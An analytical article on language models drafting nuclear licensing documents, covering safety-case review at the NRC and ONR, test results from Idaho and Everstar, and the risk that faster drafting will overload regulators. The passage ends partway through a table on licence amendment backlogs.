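# AI-drafted safety cases and the regulators who must review them

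## What is a safety case, and how does a regulator review one?

Companies that want to build or run a hazardous plant, such as a nuclear reactor, must first persuade a regulator in writing that it is safe. Language models can now draft much of that writing in days instead of weeks. Review has not sped up as much, because it depends on a limited supply of specialists in fields such as reactor physics and structural engineering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, also expects an influx of new reactor applications and has strict timelines for reviewing them, according to its *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (Federal Register, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for advanced reactors, had already warned in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) that a surge of applications would test the agency's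 capacity. Whether safety suffers depends on what the documents are for and what reviewers do with them.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A case for a pump in a factory cooling loop therefore does not carry over to the same pump in a reactor. Under a widely used definition, which appears in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the case should also be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". In practice, the term covers a hierarchy of documents, with an overall safety report at the top, reports on individual systems below it, and calculations, test results and training records at the bottom.

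American reactor applicants file a safety analysis report, in which they describe the design and analyse its hazards. The report serves much the same purpose as a safety case, though they do not usually call it one.

Obtaining a licence is only one purpose of a safety case. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regards the operator as the main user, since managers, designers and maintenance crews need the document to know which limits they must respect and why. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced shorter guidance meant to return safety cases to practical use, because operators had sometimes produced them mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, take a similar view of licensing in general. They say its aim is to reason about the plant's safety, explore the trade-offs between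 designs and communicate why the plant is safe. They conclude that AI drafting cannot serve that aim, but that conclusion needs evidence of its own.

### A worked example

ONR expects a safety case to link its claims, through arguments, to evidence. *Safety cases*, ONR's new guide for inspectors, gives the example of a claim that the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms) in normal operation and anticipated faults. Another barrier, further out, is the containment, the sealed steel or concrete structure around the reactor. A small safety case for the containment, with invented numbers, might run as follows.

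- **Claim.** After the worst accident that the plant must withstand, the containment leaks no more than 0.1 per cent of the air inside it per day, and at that rate a person at the site boundary receives less than the permitted dose, here 250 millisieverts in the first two hours.
- **Argument.** At 0.1 per cent a day, about 0.008 per cent of the air escapes in two hours. Engineers estimate how much radioactive material is in that air, how far the wind dilutes it and how much the person breathes in. They arrive at 100 millisieverts. Dose rises in proportion to the leak rate, so the leak would have to reach 0.25 per cent a day before the dose hit the limit.
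- **Evidence.** There is the calculation itself, a report that validates the computer code, and a test in which engineers sealed the building, pumped it up to accident pressure and measured a loss of 0.06 per cent a day.

All of this can look right while the claim is false. The engineers may have run the test just after servicing the valves, which will leak more in a year's time. The calculation may assume that water sprays will wash particles out of the air, when the accident has cut off the electricity the sprays need. Or the 0.1 per cent may come from an earlier version of the design. These faults don't show in the claim or the argument, so a reviewer has to check whether the calculation and the test record describe the same plant in the same condition.

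### British goals and American rules

British law sets a goal for operators and largely lets them choose how to meet it. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually express as reducing risks to as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which ONR's *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023) relies on. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may decline a precaution only if these are greatly out of proportion to the risk, and must prove this in court.

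So in Britain, an operator that had shown the dose from the leak was under the limit would still need to explain why it did not fit better valve seals and halve the leak. ONR warns its inspectors that meeting the numerical criteria does not by itself establish that a plant is acceptably safe. Licence Condition 23 of the standard nuclear site licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case. The operator decides how to build it, and inspectors should consider an unfamiliar approach on its merits if it achieves equivalent safety.

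The NRC is more prescriptive. Its regulations and guidance detail what an application must contain and many of the criteria a design must meet, and much of the review consists of checking the application against them. An American applicant would show that the calculated dose is below the limit and that the leak test follows an accepted method, but would not normally have to argue that every further reduction would cost too much.

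This is a difference of degree. British operators also face fixed dose limits and some absolute duties. In the United States, a 2026 meeting transcript published by the NRC records its expert advisory committee describing the committee's streamlined reviews as taking an "integrated safety case approach" that complements the staff's detailed compliance work. The difference probably still matters for AI drafting, because text that answers a published list of criteria is easier to produce from old examples than an argument about what else the designers could reasonably have done.

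### The steps of an NRC review

The process begins with pre-application talks, in which a developer explains its design to NRC staff, points out unusual features and learns what questions to expect. At least 12 companies were in such talks in 2024, according to *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, a guide from the Washington think tank Third Way.

When the application arrives, staff first carry out an acceptance review to check that it is complete enough to examine. They would check that it contains a containment leak analysis, for example, but not until later whether the analysis is correct. If the application passes, they docket it, or formally open the case.

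The regulator then divides the safety analysis report among specialists for technical review. One may check the accident doses, another the containment structure and a third the valves. Each part gets a reviewer with the relevant expertise, but a mismatch between two chapters can go unnoticed when different people read them.

Reviewers who cannot settle a point from the text can seek more information in several ways. They can send a request for additional information, a formal written question that the applicant must answer during the review. They can also hold an audit to examine the calculations and records behind the application, which the applicant often keeps in its own files. Both take effort from reviewers and applicants. After the review of NuScale's small reactor design, which produced a final safety evaluation in August 2020, NRC staff listed lessons that included improvements to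 requests and audits, and problems that arise when a design is unfinished or changes during licensing.

The strongest tool is confirmatory analysis, a calculation that the regulator runs itself to check the applicant's result. For the containment, NRC staff might model the accident with their own code and see whether they also get about 100 millisieverts. Agreement would be good evidence that the applicant did the calculation properly, but weaker evidence about the plant itself, because the staff would take the building's volume, the valve data and the spray system from the applicant's description. If those inputs are wrong, both calculations can give the same wrong answer.

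Staff record their conclusions in the safety evaluation, the regulator's written finding on whether the application meets the safety rules. They also prepare an environmental impact statement. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Enabling High Volume Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Energy* (2024) identified these two documents, and the hearing that ended the process at the time, as the steps that most constrain how many applications the NRC can handle. All three were the regulator's work, so faster drafting by applicants does not directly ease these constraints.

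The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a statutory body, separate from the NRC staff, of up to 15 experts from industry, universities, national laboratories and government. Its reviews have led to many new safety requirements and design changes, according to the American Nuclear Society. The committee increasingly works in parallel with the staff, starting soon after acceptance. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that would narrow the committee's remit to focus on novel or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments.

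Since 1957, the law has required the regulator to hold a hearing on every application for a reactor construction permit, even if nobody objects. The NRC long held this hearing after its staff had finished their review, to confirm that the review was adequate. In June 2026 the Commission moved it to about 30 days after docketing. It is now a public meeting, preferably near the proposed site, where an NRC facilitator presides and residents can speak. People who want to contest a specific safety, security or environmental issue can still request a separate hearing.

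The NRC made the change because the law never specified what the mandatory hearing should examine, the old format gave the public no chance to take part, and preparing for it took up staff time that could go into reviews. The Commission also noted in the Federal Register that staff already consult it and the advisory committee on significant new designs, so a further formal check was "simply unnecessary". That argument is fair for a first-of-a-kind reactor. But when an application looks routine, the hearing no longer tests the staff's conclusions and the committee may do little to check them under the new rule, so more depends on the staff being right.

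Before the NRC licenses a reactor to operate, it must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. This standard requires less than certainty, and neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the licensing rules assign it a probability. The finding is a technical judgement made by people who have checked only some of the evidence themselves.

### Review by sampling

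ONR is unusually open about not assessing everything. Its manual for inspectors, *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, states that "it is seldom possible or necessary to assess a submission in its entirety" (Dallas, 2022). Inspectors read the top-level claims and arguments broadly, then spend most of their effort where stakes, novelty or uncertainty are high, with a few samples from less important areas. NRC staff cover an application chapter by chapter, but they too examine some matters far more deeply than others and repeat only a few of the calculations.

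Dallas recommends a technique called the "deep thin slice", in which an inspector picks a narrow topic and traces it, through several layers of references if necessary, to the data on which a claim rests. For the containment, the inspector might examine a single valve's place in the accident calculation, its leak test and the calibration of the instrument that measured the leak. The manual calls the method very good at revealing generic weaknesses. A sample is more likely to catch these because they recur. If inspectors check a random 10 per cent of the detailed claims and recognise every error they meet, they have a 10 per cent chance of catching a mistake that occurs once. If the applicant has made the same kind of mistake in 20 places, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. With a 5 per cent sample, the chances drop to 5 per cent and about 64 per cent.

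Inspectors do better than random sampling would on the most important claims, because they deliberately select those claims to check. But finding no errors in a sample is reassuring about the rest of the submission only to the extent that the same people produced it to the same standard. Sampling is good at exposing a careless organisation but poor at finding an isolated mistake in careful work.

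Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no text to sample. Dallas therefore advises inspectors to work out for themselves what a submission ought to cover before they have read much of it, and then compare. An inspector who had listed "loss of power to the sprays" beforehand would notice its absence, while one who simply followed the applicant's well-organised chapter might not. The manual also urges caution about documents with vast amounts of evidence but little argument, or long arguments but little evidence, and inspectors may reject a submission that fails to make its case. When time is short, they may sample fewer areas but should not examine them less rigorously.

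### What the applicant must know and disclose

The regulator does not redo the applicant's work, so it depends on the applicant's competence and candour. American rules address candour in 10 CFR 50.9, which the NRC publishes as *Completeness and accuracy of information*. It requires whatever an applicant or licensee provides to the Commission to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information* sets out the same duty in Part 53, a newer licensing route.

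The second paragraph of 50.9 requires a company to report information with significant implications for public health and safety within two working days of identifying it. The company breaks this duty only if it fails to report something whose significance it has already identified. That is reasonable as a rule about honesty, but it gives little protection against a company that does not understand its own application well enough to recognize what is significant. The first paragraph still applies to such a company, but no one can enforce it until someone discovers the error.

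Understanding hazards is central to the British framework. Under Principle FP.4 of ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge safety cases, operators must demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards of their site or facility. In the existing edition, they do this through a "comprehensive and systematic" approach to safety assessment. The draft of a new edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps the demand for understanding but says the assessment must be "suitable and sufficient". ONR consulted on the draft until 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

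Operators have always bought some of their safety analysis from suppliers, and FP.4 covers that work too. They must show that they are an "intelligent customer" for it, able to judge what a supplier has given them. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* likewise requires the licensee itself to have sufficient knowledge of the plant design and the safety case. ONR now applies much the same thinking to AI. Under its new guide, a safety case should be transparent about where and how its authors used AI, whether to draft text, compile arguments or carry out analysis, and the operator should satisfy itself that the material is fit for purpose. An operator whose engineers could not explain where the 0.1 per cent leak limit came from would fall short of FP.4 even if the number was right.

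## How does AI draft licensing documents, and how good are the drafts?

A language model learns a good deal about nuclear reactors in training, but usually very little about the particular reactor in an application. If an engineer asks it to draft a chapter on the containment, it may fill the gaps with values typical of other plants. Statements that are false or unsupported by the sources are called hallucinations. Developers of drafting tools try to prevent them with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model first fetches passages from chosen documents, such as the applicant's design descriptions and calculations, and then bases its text on them.

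### From source documents to a draft chapter

Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility with nuclear plants, runs a system of this kind, which de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, describe in detail. Its staff use it for filings about electricity prices, but the method carries over to a licensing chapter. The steps are roughly these:

1. Software converts the source documents to plain text and splits them into chunks. Ontario's chunks have 500 to 800 tokens, or about 400 to 600 words, and each carries a label for the document it came from.
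2. A second program, the embedding model, turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists go into an index.
3. For each section of the chapter, the software searches the index for chunks that match the writer's instructions, and ranks them.
4. The language model receives the best chunks together with the instructions, for instance to describe the containment and state its leak limit, and writes the section.
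5. A further pass checks the section against the instructions and the sources, and the tool adds references to the documents it used.

De Costa and colleagues rank chunks of text by the score S = αM + (1 − α)K, where M is a chunk's similarity in meaning to the search, K is its overlap in keywords and α sets the balance between them. Suppose the right page of the design description scores 0.8 on both measures, while a page of general guidance for the same type of reactor scores 0.9 on both. The guidance ranks higher because the score measures how closely a passage matches the search, not whether it applies to this plant. Ontario's system therefore excludes documents from the wrong filing before it ranks anything.

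This kind of mistake has happened in a test at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) asked a small Microsoft model for the design pressure of the containment at the Farley plant in Alabama. The correct answer is 54 pounds per square inch, but the search returned a generic template with 55 in brackets, probably as a placeholder for each plant to replace, and the model answered 55. In another trial, the model misread MSLB ("main steam line break") as "minor stationary leak". In a third, the search found nothing relevant and the model answered correctly from memory, although it had been instructed to admit when it was unsure.

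A system that searches only once cannot recover from a bad search. Fetching more text helps up to a point, but it costs more and makes the relevant facts harder for the model to pick out. In Ontario's newer versions, the model works as an agent. It searches for a few chunks, rewords the search if they look unhelpful, opens a whole document when one seems promising, and hands parts of the job to other agents. Complex questions typically take it 10 to 20 minutes.

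### The Idaho case study

The most detailed public test of a drafted safety chapter also comes from Idaho. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had a Microsoft tool write one chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis. The Department of Energy requires this document, which serves much the same purpose as a safety analysis report, when it authorises a reactor itself instead of leaving that to the NRC. The chapter gave an overview of DOME, its site and its safety case. DOME is a test facility inside the containment of an old experimental reactor, and it can host small reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat. The team assumed that it would house a gas-cooled microreactor that exists only as a generic design.

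They took the outline from industry guidance, wrote instructions for each section and loaded design descriptions, engineering calculations and hazard evaluations for the tool to search. They also connected it to the laboratory's database of design requirements. The tool used separate AI agents to coordinate, research, write and review. All ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because the government's secure cloud did not yet offer anything newer.

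The clearest error was in the leak limit for the containment. The design document requires the containment to leak less than 5,500 cubic centimetres per second when engineers pressurise it to 10 pounds per square inch. The tool wrote 10,500, which none of the sources supported. If that limit remained in a final safety analysis, the building could leak almost twice as much as its designers had allowed and still appear to pass its test.

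Nuclear safety analysts who read the whole chapter found more problems. The chapter described boric acid control, which is used in water-cooled reactors, and an emergency core cooling system that this design does not rely on. It gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, 30 times what DOME can host. It omitted important facts about the facility, and some sections only described what they should contain. The text also included leftover instructions and exchanges between the AI agents.

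Any editor would notice the leftover instructions. The incorrect leak limit is more worrying because its size is plausible, its units are right and the rest of the sentence is correct, so a reviewer could catch it only by comparing it with the design document.

Some of the faults had little to do with the language model. The team had written the instructions without the safety analysts' help. The search component could not read tables or figures, which held many of the missing parameters, and the feature that checks a whole document for consistency was not working. Other missing values, such as the margin by which the control system can shut the reactor down, did not exist yet because the design was not final.

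Even so, the analysts estimated that starting from this draft would save about half the time needed to write the analysis by hand. The result is more impressive because the people who operated the tool were not safety specialists. However, nobody tested the estimate by turning the draft into a finished chapter and timing the work.

### Newer models and search settings

Sinha Roy and colleagues also gave two newer chatbots the same instructions for one section, on the plant's major structures. They scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

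| Quality | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail and meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

Both newer models gave the correct leak limit, but ChatGPT did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. It still got full marks for factual correctness, so that score is a poor guide to omissions. Claude described the protection system at length and cited a document and section number for each technical point.

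Even the top-scoring draft, which Sinha Roy and colleagues gave a 5, has a passage that a reviewer should query. Claude wrote that the protection system uses "2-out-of-4" voting, which means that any two of four channels can trigger a shutdown, but then described only three, A, B and C. There may be a good explanation, such as a fourth channel elsewhere or an unfinished source document, but Sinha Roy and colleagues do not give one.

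The systems also differed in more than their models. The newer models ran as ordinary chatbots, while GPT-4o ran through Microsoft's tool and its search settings, so part of the gap may come from how each system found its material. The team attributes the gap mainly to GPT-4o being an older model. That is plausible because both newer models did much better on basic facts, but one section is a small sample.

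The search settings also affected the drafts. The team redrafted the same section repeatedly with the Microsoft tool, changing one setting at a time. One setting, the relevance threshold, determines how closely a chunk must match the search before the model receives it. At 20 per cent, the draft included decontamination facilities and a secondary control centre. Many nuclear sites have these, but the team could not clearly trace them to the documents for this site. At 100 per cent, the text stayed close to its sources but left out useful details, including the wind and snow loads. Thresholds of 60 to 80 per cent kept the draft to the expected outline.

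The number and size of the text chunks also affected the draft. When the tool could take only one chunk from each document, the draft read like a standard template, probably because the model had too few facts. With eight chunks, the draft described individual cooling systems but left a blank where the facility's name should have been. Chunks of 600 tokens gave the densest technical detail, while at 2,400 tokens the draft repeated its description of the reactor building almost word for word.

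The team drafted most of these versions only once, and the tool produces different text each time, so chance may explain some of the differences. If the pattern is real, two applicants could use the same model and get drafts of quite different reliability, so a regulator would learn little from the model's name alone.

### The Everstar demonstration

The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, had worked faster, producing a 208-page licensing document in one day. A team typically takes four to six weeks to do this. The document corresponds to chapter 5 of an NRC application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), and concerns the same kind of generic gas-cooled reactor that Idaho had used.

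Gordian also works by retrieval. Its task was to convert a safety analysis from the Department's format into the NRC's. It could draw on safety analyses that specialists had already written for the reactor, the DOME facility and the Idaho site, on federal regulations, and on the NRC's public document library. Experts wrote instructions for each step that required the model to cite its sources, listed what every section must contain and explained how to check its own work.

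This makes the demonstration narrower than the headline figure implies. Experts had already identified and analysed the hazards, and the AI rearranged and rewrote their findings. Guerra and Khlaaf object that the aim of licensing is to reason about the plant, but their objection has less force against this kind of conversion than against a tool that drafts a safety case from scratch. Even so, an engineer who rewrites an analysis for new requirements may notice that it does not quite fit them, and the applicant loses some of that benefit if the AI does the rewriting instead.

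A Department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the one expert who reviewed the output had found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the first complete version, which engineers then correct. The reviewer also credited the tool with pointing out missing or inconsistent information in its sources. This is an advantage over the Idaho drafts, because a flagged gap is much easier to deal with than an invented value.

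The spokesperson acknowledged that Gordian did not always distinguish a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. For example, a reactor's coolant might normally leave the core at 700 to 750°C and have a safety limit of 900°C. If a draft gives 900°C as the top of the normal range, operators could run the reactor with no safety margin. If it gives 750°C as the safety limit, a harmless fluctuation becomes a reportable violation. Both numbers are in the source documents, so checking that each number has a source would not catch either mistake. Such a basic confusion is hard to reconcile with the Department's description of Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred".

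The single day covers only generating the text, and excludes writing the instructions and the expert's corrections afterwards. Comparing it with four to six weeks, or 20 to 30 working days, gives a speed-up of 20 to 30 times for that step alone. The Idaho analysts tried to allow for corrections and estimated a time saving of 50 per cent, which is a speed-up of two. Better drafts than GPT-4o's should need less correction, so the true speed-up for a finished chapter is probably between these figures, and nearer two if engineers check every number. It could be much closer to 20 to 30 if the applicant skips the checking.

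The Department also cited a study by the National Reactor Innovation Center, the Idaho programme behind DOME, as evidence that AI could cut both drafting time and regulatory review time by up to 50 per cent. No regulator took part in the February case study, which the same programme sponsored. It supports only the claim about drafting time, and only as an estimate.

### Licence amendment requests

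Operating plants produce a steady flow of licensing documents. A plant must send the NRC a licence amendment request before making a change that crosses the thresholds in the regulation 10 CFR 50.59. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could draft such requests for power uprates, in which a plant seeks permission to run at higher power. It compared the drafts with a real request that the NRC had approved, for a 1.7 per cent uprate at Farley. No such comparison was possible for DOME.

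A system based on GPT-4o drafted the section of Farley's request on the mechanisms that move the control rods, using the relevant sections of other plants' requests. A specialist judged the wording mostly acceptable. But the draft stated that updated earthquake and accident loads were within the allowable limits, although nobody had calculated those loads. It also gave the highest temperature of the coolant entering the reactor as 554.2°F instead of 541.1°F.

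The false statement about loads very likely came from the examples. The request from the Byron and Braidwood plants, which the model had seen, contains nearly the same sentence, and there it presumably described real work. Until recently, an engineer wrote such a sentence after doing the calculation. A language model can write it without the calculation, and a reader can't tell from the wording whether the calculation was done. An applicant that left the sentence in would be giving the NRC false information, even if the loads later turned out to be fine.

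The system still made errors when it could also search Farley's own documents. It wrote 553.8°F, cited the wrong edition of the engineering code and again reported a review that had not taken place. A smaller model, which the team had trained further on the NRC's document library, essentially copied the section from another plant, Catawba.

The team then generated Farley's entire technical attachment, which runs to 144 pages in the original, and scored each version's resemblance to the real one from 0 to 1. Retrieval made no significant difference; the average score was 0.38 without it and 0.37 with it. This is weaker evidence against retrieval than it seems, because the score measures general resemblance and can miss an error such as a wrong temperature. Showing the model the matching section from other plants' requests did help, raising the GPT-4o system's score from 0.26 to 0.39, but these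 examples are also the likely source of the claims about work that nobody had done.

The systems did better at looking things up. In one trial, the search picked 10 pages out of 10,530, and the GPT-4o system correctly extracted a design temperature and pressure from them. The researchers also asked five stronger models from early 2025 for the containment design pressures of 11 reactors. One, an OpenAI model that spent about eight minutes researching each answer, got every value right, while the other four were right between a third and two-thirds of the time. But the best model got Braidwood's pressure wrong when the researchers reworded the question slightly to ask for the answer in a named unit.

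Before a plant files a request, it has to work out whether it needs one, and companies sell AI for this step too. In *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, a presentation on the NRC's website, Fox reports asking Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model of 2025, to screen a postponed valve test. The result looked professional but used four screening questions, while Fox says the industry's guidance has two. Fox runs Nuclearn, which sells a more elaborate system that makes more than 80 calls to a language model for the first stage alone, and so has a commercial reason to call simple retrieval unusable. But Fox is also cautious about Nuclearn's product, considering the two early stages ready for use but saying it is difficult to guide AI to the rigour of human engineers in the full evaluation, which requires the most engineering judgement.

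Part of that difficulty is that the Farley request relies on specialised programs such as VIPRE-01, which calculates heat flow in the reactor core. A language model cannot replace such a program by describing its results. It would need access to the program and the skill to run it correctly. Mapes and colleagues concluded that AI should draft parts of an uprate request but leave the complete request to people. Agents that run engineering software could change this, but their calculations would then need checking as well as their prose.

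### Tools already in use

Nuclear companies are already adopting AI without waiting for better tests. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant for American plants developed with industry bodies, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). By October, AI was available for use in operations at nearly all of the country's 94 reactors, and most had adopted it, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). These figures cover operations in general, so they do not show how many plants use AI to write to the regulator.

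Atomic Canyon also worked with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on a model based on more than 50 million pages of NRC documents. The laboratory's director, Stephen Streiffer, told Axios (*AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing*, 2025) that AI helps both regulators and builders "make sure that there are no gaps in the safety analysis", with people doing the final validation. But specialised training does not guarantee this. When Mapes and colleagues tested three language models on 450 questions about the Farley request, they tried an earlier Atomic Canyon search model built for nuclear vocabulary. All three scored lower with it than with a simple keyword search, and the GPT-4o system did best with no search at all, at 59 out of 100.

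It is hard to find a named reactor application that AI is publicly known to have drafted. The nearest case is Aalo Atomics, a developer of small sodium-cooled reactors. Guidroz (2025) announced in *Aalo Atomics Collaborates With Microsoft to Advance AI-driven Solutions in Nuclear* that the company was using the same Microsoft permitting software that Idaho tested. Microsoft credits the software with cutting Aalo's permitting work by 92 per cent and saving an estimated $80 million a year.

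The claimed saving is far larger than the Idaho analysts expected, and the claim comes from the company that sells the software. "Permitting" is also a broad term. Aalo has used the system to build agents for site selection and environmental reporting, according to a separate Microsoft account, and savings on those tasks are weak evidence of savings on the safety analysis. The claim would be more convincing if Aalo published the hours its engineers spent on one safety chapter, including corrections.

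Results for safety cases outside the nuclear industry are similar to those of the Idaho tests. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reviews several earlier experiments. In one from 2023, GPT-4 had moderate success in laying out safety cases as diagrams of claims and evidence. Another, from 2025, found AI output "relatively good" but insufficient for certifying critical systems without human help.

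### What the tests leave out

The newest model named in these nuclear tests is Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, and developers have since released considerably stronger ones. No comparable results on licensing chapters have appeared for the models of late 2026. Two models had already stopped writing 10,500 for 5,500 by February, so there is little reason to assume that newer ones still do. It is less clear that they have stopped leaving things out or reporting work that nobody did, because few of the tests included systematic checks for these faults.

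Each of the two big drafting demonstrations covered a single chapter, but a full safety analysis report has many, and they can contradict one another. Idaho's consistency check was not working, so the case study could not show whether AI would make such contradictions rarer or more common. AI could plausibly make them rarer, because software can compare every mention of a number much more thoroughly than a person can. But a tool that drafts each section separately may also introduce differences that a single author would have avoided.

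The reactor in both demonstrations was hypothetical, which made the task harder because some of the data did not exist. But it also spared the AI the years of superseded drawings, late design changes and calculations referring to an earlier version that a real project accumulates. These cause particular trouble for retrieval, because an outdated document matches a query just as closely as the current one.

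No one compared the drafts with human ones for accuracy, either. The Idaho team had no finished chapter in the same format to compare with theirs, and the Department compared only the time taken. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that even minute errors can compromise safety thresholds, and the invented leak limit illustrates the danger. But engineers also copy wrong numbers from old reports. The case for a ban depends on whether AI drafts contain more or worse errors than human drafts after the applicant has checked them, and no published test has measured this.

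The evaluators were few and not entirely independent. One expert assessed the Everstar document for a department that wants to speed up licensing, and the Idaho laboratory tested a tool from its own partner, Microsoft. Idaho's candid list of faults suggests that the partnership did not distort its findings much. More important, no regulator has ruled on any of the drafts. An NRC reviewer must decide whether a chapter supports a finding of reasonable assurance, which is a higher standard than an analyst applies when asking whether it is a useful start.

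The Department plans to build an AI agent that reviews drafts before submission, and it wants a formal working group with the NRC. It also plans a pilot using approved safety analyses that companies volunteer. The pilot would be a better test than any so far, because reviewers could compare what the AI wrote about a real plant with a version the authorities had already accepted.

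## What happens when applications arrive faster than they can be reviewed?

Even if AI drafts were as accurate as human ones, a regulator's specialists would still have to review them, and they can do only a limited amount of work each year. When too many applications arrive, either they wait longer or each one gets less attention. Which happens depends largely on the rules on deadlines and fees.

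### If applications wait

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator can complete 10 reviews a year and takes applications in the order they arrive. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from filing to decision, in years, is

1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of reviews the regulator can complete in a year and λ is the number of applications that arrive. With 8 arrivals a year, the average is half a year. With 9.5, it is two years. Arrivals have risen by only 19 per cent and the regulator still has capacity to spare, yet applicants wait four times as long. This happens because arrivals are irregular. One year may bring 14 applications and another 5, and reviewers cannot use the quiet year to read documents that nobody has sent yet. With 12 arrivals a year, the formula no longer applies, and the backlog grows by two a year for as long as the imbalance lasts.

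Longer documents cause delays just as more documents do. If AI drafting leaves the number of applications at 8 a year but makes each take 20 per cent longer to review, capacity falls from 10 a year to about 8.3. The average time from submission to decision then rises from half a year to three years.

The model represents the regulator as a single team that reviews one application at a time, but the NRC runs many reviews at once. It also hears about most reactor projects years in advance, so it can plan for them better than the formula assumes. Delays in real queues still rise steeply as spare capacity runs out.

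### If the deadline is fixed

When applications wait in a queue, each one still gets its full hours of review. A fixed deadline removes that protection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers have 60,000 hours for a 12,000-page application, or 5 hours a page. If the applicant files 36,000 pages instead, they have 1 hour and 40 minutes a page. They could still spend 5 hours on each page they examine, but they would reach only a third of the application. If they chose those pages at random, a mistake that occurs once would have a two in three chance of going unexamined.

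Much of the extra text in a longer safety case may be repetition that an experienced reviewer can skim, so three times as many pages need not mean three times as much to check. But the reviewer has to read some of the text to find that out, and a familiar passage may contain a new assumption.

A regulator that reaches its deadline before finishing a review can refuse the application, and if it did so reliably, applicants would have a good reason to be brief. However, it is hard to refuse a large project because its paperwork was too long, especially when the government has told the regulator to speed up.

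### Executive Order 14300 and the rules of 2026

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, calls for decisions within 18 months on new reactors and within 12 months on keeping existing ones running. It also tells the NRC to enforce these deadlines by capping its fees, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). The order requires the agency to reduce its staff, although it says new-reactor licensing may need more people.

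The NRC adopted the 12- and 18-month timelines as targets almost immediately. At the end of June 2026, it was still leaving binding deadlines for final decisions to a later rule, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026).

The fee caps that took effect on 1 October 2026 could lead to longer applications. The NRC bills applicants for its reviewers' time, so an applicant that filed three times as many pages used to risk a much larger bill. Once the bill reaches the cap, extra pages no longer increase it. The NRC must then pay for the extra review hours from elsewhere in its budget or do without them.

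The target dates usually run from the day staff accept an application, so part of the queue can form before then. In spring 2026 staff accepted an application for a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee more than three weeks later than planned, because they were waiting for missing information from the company. The acceptance review is a useful safeguard against unfinished applications, but it is less useful against AI drafts because it checks mainly for completeness, and a language model can easily produce a chapter with something under every heading.

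The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the NRC write procedures for scheduling reviews of incomplete applications. The NRC declined in April 2026, saying it was unlikely to accept any, according to an update to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023). But it does accept some applications in parts. In September 2025 it accepted two parts of Fermi America's application for four large reactors in Texas before the company had submitted the site-specific safety information.

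Other rule changes aim to reduce the work that each application requires. The Part 53 route for advanced reactors took effect in April 2026. The NRC has also proposed a route for building very small reactors in large numbers, and a faster one for designs that the Department of Energy or the military has already authorised and tested. According to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh told senators that the agency would use the Department's fuel tests instead of repeating them, but did not directly answer when they asked how it would check the data. If the first agency checked the work properly, reusing it saves time without reducing safety. If not, both agencies could miss the same mistake in a document that AI has converted from the Department's format to the NRC's.

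The case for reusing earlier work is strongest when a design has already been built. In April 2026 the NRC accepted a request to renew its certification of the AP1000, a large reactor that operates at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and planned to finish the safety evaluation in four months. The number of applications a regulator can review therefore depends on how many are new in substance, as well as on how many staff it has.

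### A growing backlog

The NRC already has a growing queue of licence amendment requests from operating plants. The NRC's figures for four recent quarters are:

| Period | Requests submitted | Reviews completed | Open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
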